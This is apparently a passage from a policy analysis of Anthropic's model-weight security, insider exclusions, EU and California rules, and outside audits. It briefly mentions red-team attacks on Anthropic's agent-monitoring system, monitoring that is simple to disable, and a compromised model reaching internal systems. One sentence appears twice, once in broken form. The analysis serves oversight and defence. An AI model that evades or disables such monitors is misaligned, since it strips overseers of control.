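- check the set-up before each evaluation
- monitor the model in real time and stop any run that goes out of bounds

These rules are specific enough for Anthropic to test, but they cover evaluators, not the suppliers of sales software or forums. For those suppliers, the closest provision in the current policy recommends that developers keep "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" to prevent opportunistic theft of weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself. Such applications are hard to control, as Cathedral showed when it used them to get into Anthropic's business systems three months after the policy took effect. The intrusion reached no weights, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic missed the standard.

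### Does the 2025 boundary still hold?

Anthropic's 2025 standard did not cover targeted state programmes or about ten non-state groups that had state-level resources or backing and could build new attack chains. Other criminal hackers were in scope, however skilled.

So a three-person team that builds a new chain with AI would still be an attacker Anthropic had promised to resist. AI has made some of the attackers covered by that promise more capable, so the promise is harder to keep.

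Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. According to CyberScoop, the report finds that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals, and it describes an operation in which Chinese undergraduates produced exploits. The report covers only cases that Anthropic caught and chose to publish, so it doesn't show how many groups use AI this way.

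Anthropic can fairly reply that no intruder is known to have reached weights at any developer in 2026. It can also reply that the standard protects only weights, so the loss of sales records or even source code doesn't breach it. The standard didn't apply in Hacktron's case because the target was OpenAI.

n Hacktron's case it didn't apply at all, because the target was OpenAI.

Both replies are correct but largely inconclusive, because none of the intruders is known to have made a sustained attempt to obtain the weights. Exposed code can also put the weights at risk, because someone who reads it may learn which programs have permanent access to the weights.

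Anthropic's reason for the boundary has changed too. In 2025 it said it was leaving these attackers out because the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. In its February 2026 report, it said instead that stopping sophisticated insiders and state attackers would take more security investment than it had made. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers, and that the incentive to steal weights grows as companies close off easier ways to get an unrestricted model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects that the company is still taking only ASL-3 precautions with models that would be extremely bad to lose.

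A less noticed exclusion matters more for staff accounts. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into practice, Anthropic widened the exclusion from a few state-compromised insiders to anyone who has or can request access to systems that process weights. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a way around the model's safeguards would give many more people access to dangerous abilities.

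That exclusion covers employees, not criminals who hijack their accounts. But once logged in, a thief can do most of what the employee can. If a company doesn't claim to stop the employee, it can only claim to stop the thief if it has controls that distinguish the two, such as requiring a fresh touch of a hardware key or checking where the request comes from. Outside testers should therefore start with a stolen session belonging to someone who can request model weights, even though the employee is out of scope.

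### What has replaced it

Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends that all developers have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of AI development.

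GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reports a rather negative first reaction to the rewrite. It notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but didn't lower any existing protection. The Next Web reports that the trigger for the weapons recommendation also changed, from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says the new wording matches the danger more closely. It also sounds like a higher bar, and if it is, the call for SL4 would come later.

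Anthropic has since acted without waiting for the rest of the industry. In November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The company also described highly restricted computing clusters meant to make its model designs harder to steal. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, but the decision is some evidence that the company was not comfortable with its 2025 boundary.

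### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. An earlier draft used RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but the final text lets each company choose its own level.

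The Code's measures for unreleased weights include encryption, a register of every place that holds a copy, and access only for the people and software that need it. Companies should review those permissions at least every six months. The Code specifies multi-factor login but doesn't require hardware keys, so text-message codes might satisfy it.

Anthropic has signed the Code, but its scaling policy excludes insiders from the threats it covers. The two may be compatible, because the Code doesn't specify how capable an insider a company must stop. Anthropic also handles legal duties in separate documents, which may go further than the scaling policy.

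California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies that develop very large models and have revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of security, but companies must follow what they publish or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

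This gives companies a reason to be vague. Missing one contractor would break a developer's promise to use hardware keys for every privileged account, but probably not a promise to use "strong authentication."

Neither text says much about suppliers. A contractor or an outside tool that can read weights falls under the rules on access, but a forum that accepts staff logins is covered only by general duties, if at all. The rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap:

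| Event | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone steals weights and nobody is hurt | First report within 5 days | Probably no report |
| Someone steals weights and this leads to death or injury | First report within 5 days | Report within 15 days |
| An outsider uses a staff account to propose a code change | Unclear | Probably no report |
| A supplier leaks customers' contact details | Probably no report | Probably no report |

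Privacy law can fill part of the last gap. Korea's privacy regulator is investigating the Cathedral intrusion because the exposed records included Korean customers' details. If Cathedral had read only internal plans, the regulator would have had much less reason to investigate.

### Who can check

The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models under the AI Act. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, but the law doesn't require an independent security audit. Companies therefore arrange most checks themselves, and their SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates give little evidence of whether an attacker could reach model weights through a hijacked account.

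In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected independent experts to review its threat models, test a sample of its controls and try to break in. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review doesn't cover whether the security works.

The policy also describes a fuller external review, in which outsiders read a nearly unredacted Risk Report and publish their opinion within about a month. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must approve them. The review is compulsory when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits information a safety researcher would need. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Otherwise, review of the weight-security section is optional.

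METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has shown that closer checks are possible. Its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) drew on evidence Anthropic didn't publish. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them. Both exercises concerned the behaviour of models, but a similar test could start from a staff account or a mock supplier.

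Members of Congress can also question AI developers, but a letter from a member can't force a reply. The *Anthropic follow-up letter* from Rep. Casar's office lists questions about the July incidents that, in his view, Anthropic hadn't fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

Amodei has proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies permanently. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that by November he was also calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed firms. Embedded evaluators could see whether approvers read requests and whether old exceptions are still open, which a yearly audit might miss.

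Giving evaluators "employee-like access" would make them privileged users who work for a supplier. An attacker who breached the evaluators' organisation might gain access to several developers at once. Each developer should therefore manage the evaluators' accounts and keys itself, as for other privileged contractors, and let them inspect records and settings without being able to read model weights.

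### How much should developers publish?

The argument for secrecy is strongest for unfixed weaknesses. In its August report, Anthropic admits that some of its monitoring is simple to disable, but it leaves the details out of the public version to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. That seems right, because a list of unfixed weaknesses would save an attacker days of work, and AI makes one easier to use.

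Secrecy also has drawbacks inside the company. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says the public version omits details about current protections that could help attackers, while every full-time employee gets the complete version. An attacker who takes over any of their accounts might be able to read it. In July, Anthropic stopped promising the fully unredacted Risk Report to all regular staff and now promises it to at least 200 people. This reduces the number of accounts that could expose the report, but also the number of employees who could notice if the public version were misleading.

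The case for publishing is much stronger once a company has fixed a flaw. OpenAI has fixed its sign-in flaw, so an explanation of the original mistake would probably help other developers more than attackers. Some of those developers may have the same flaw. If that worries OpenAI, it could tell them privately first and publish a few months later.

Developers could also publish results without describing their defences. Useful figures include how many accounts have permanent access to weights, what share of privileged accounts still accept a login without a hardware key, how far outside testers got starting from a stolen staff session, and how long the company took to notice them. An attacker would learn little from most of these. A very bad figure might attract attention, so a company could give it to a reviewer first and publish it after a fixed period, whether or not the problem had been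 fixed.
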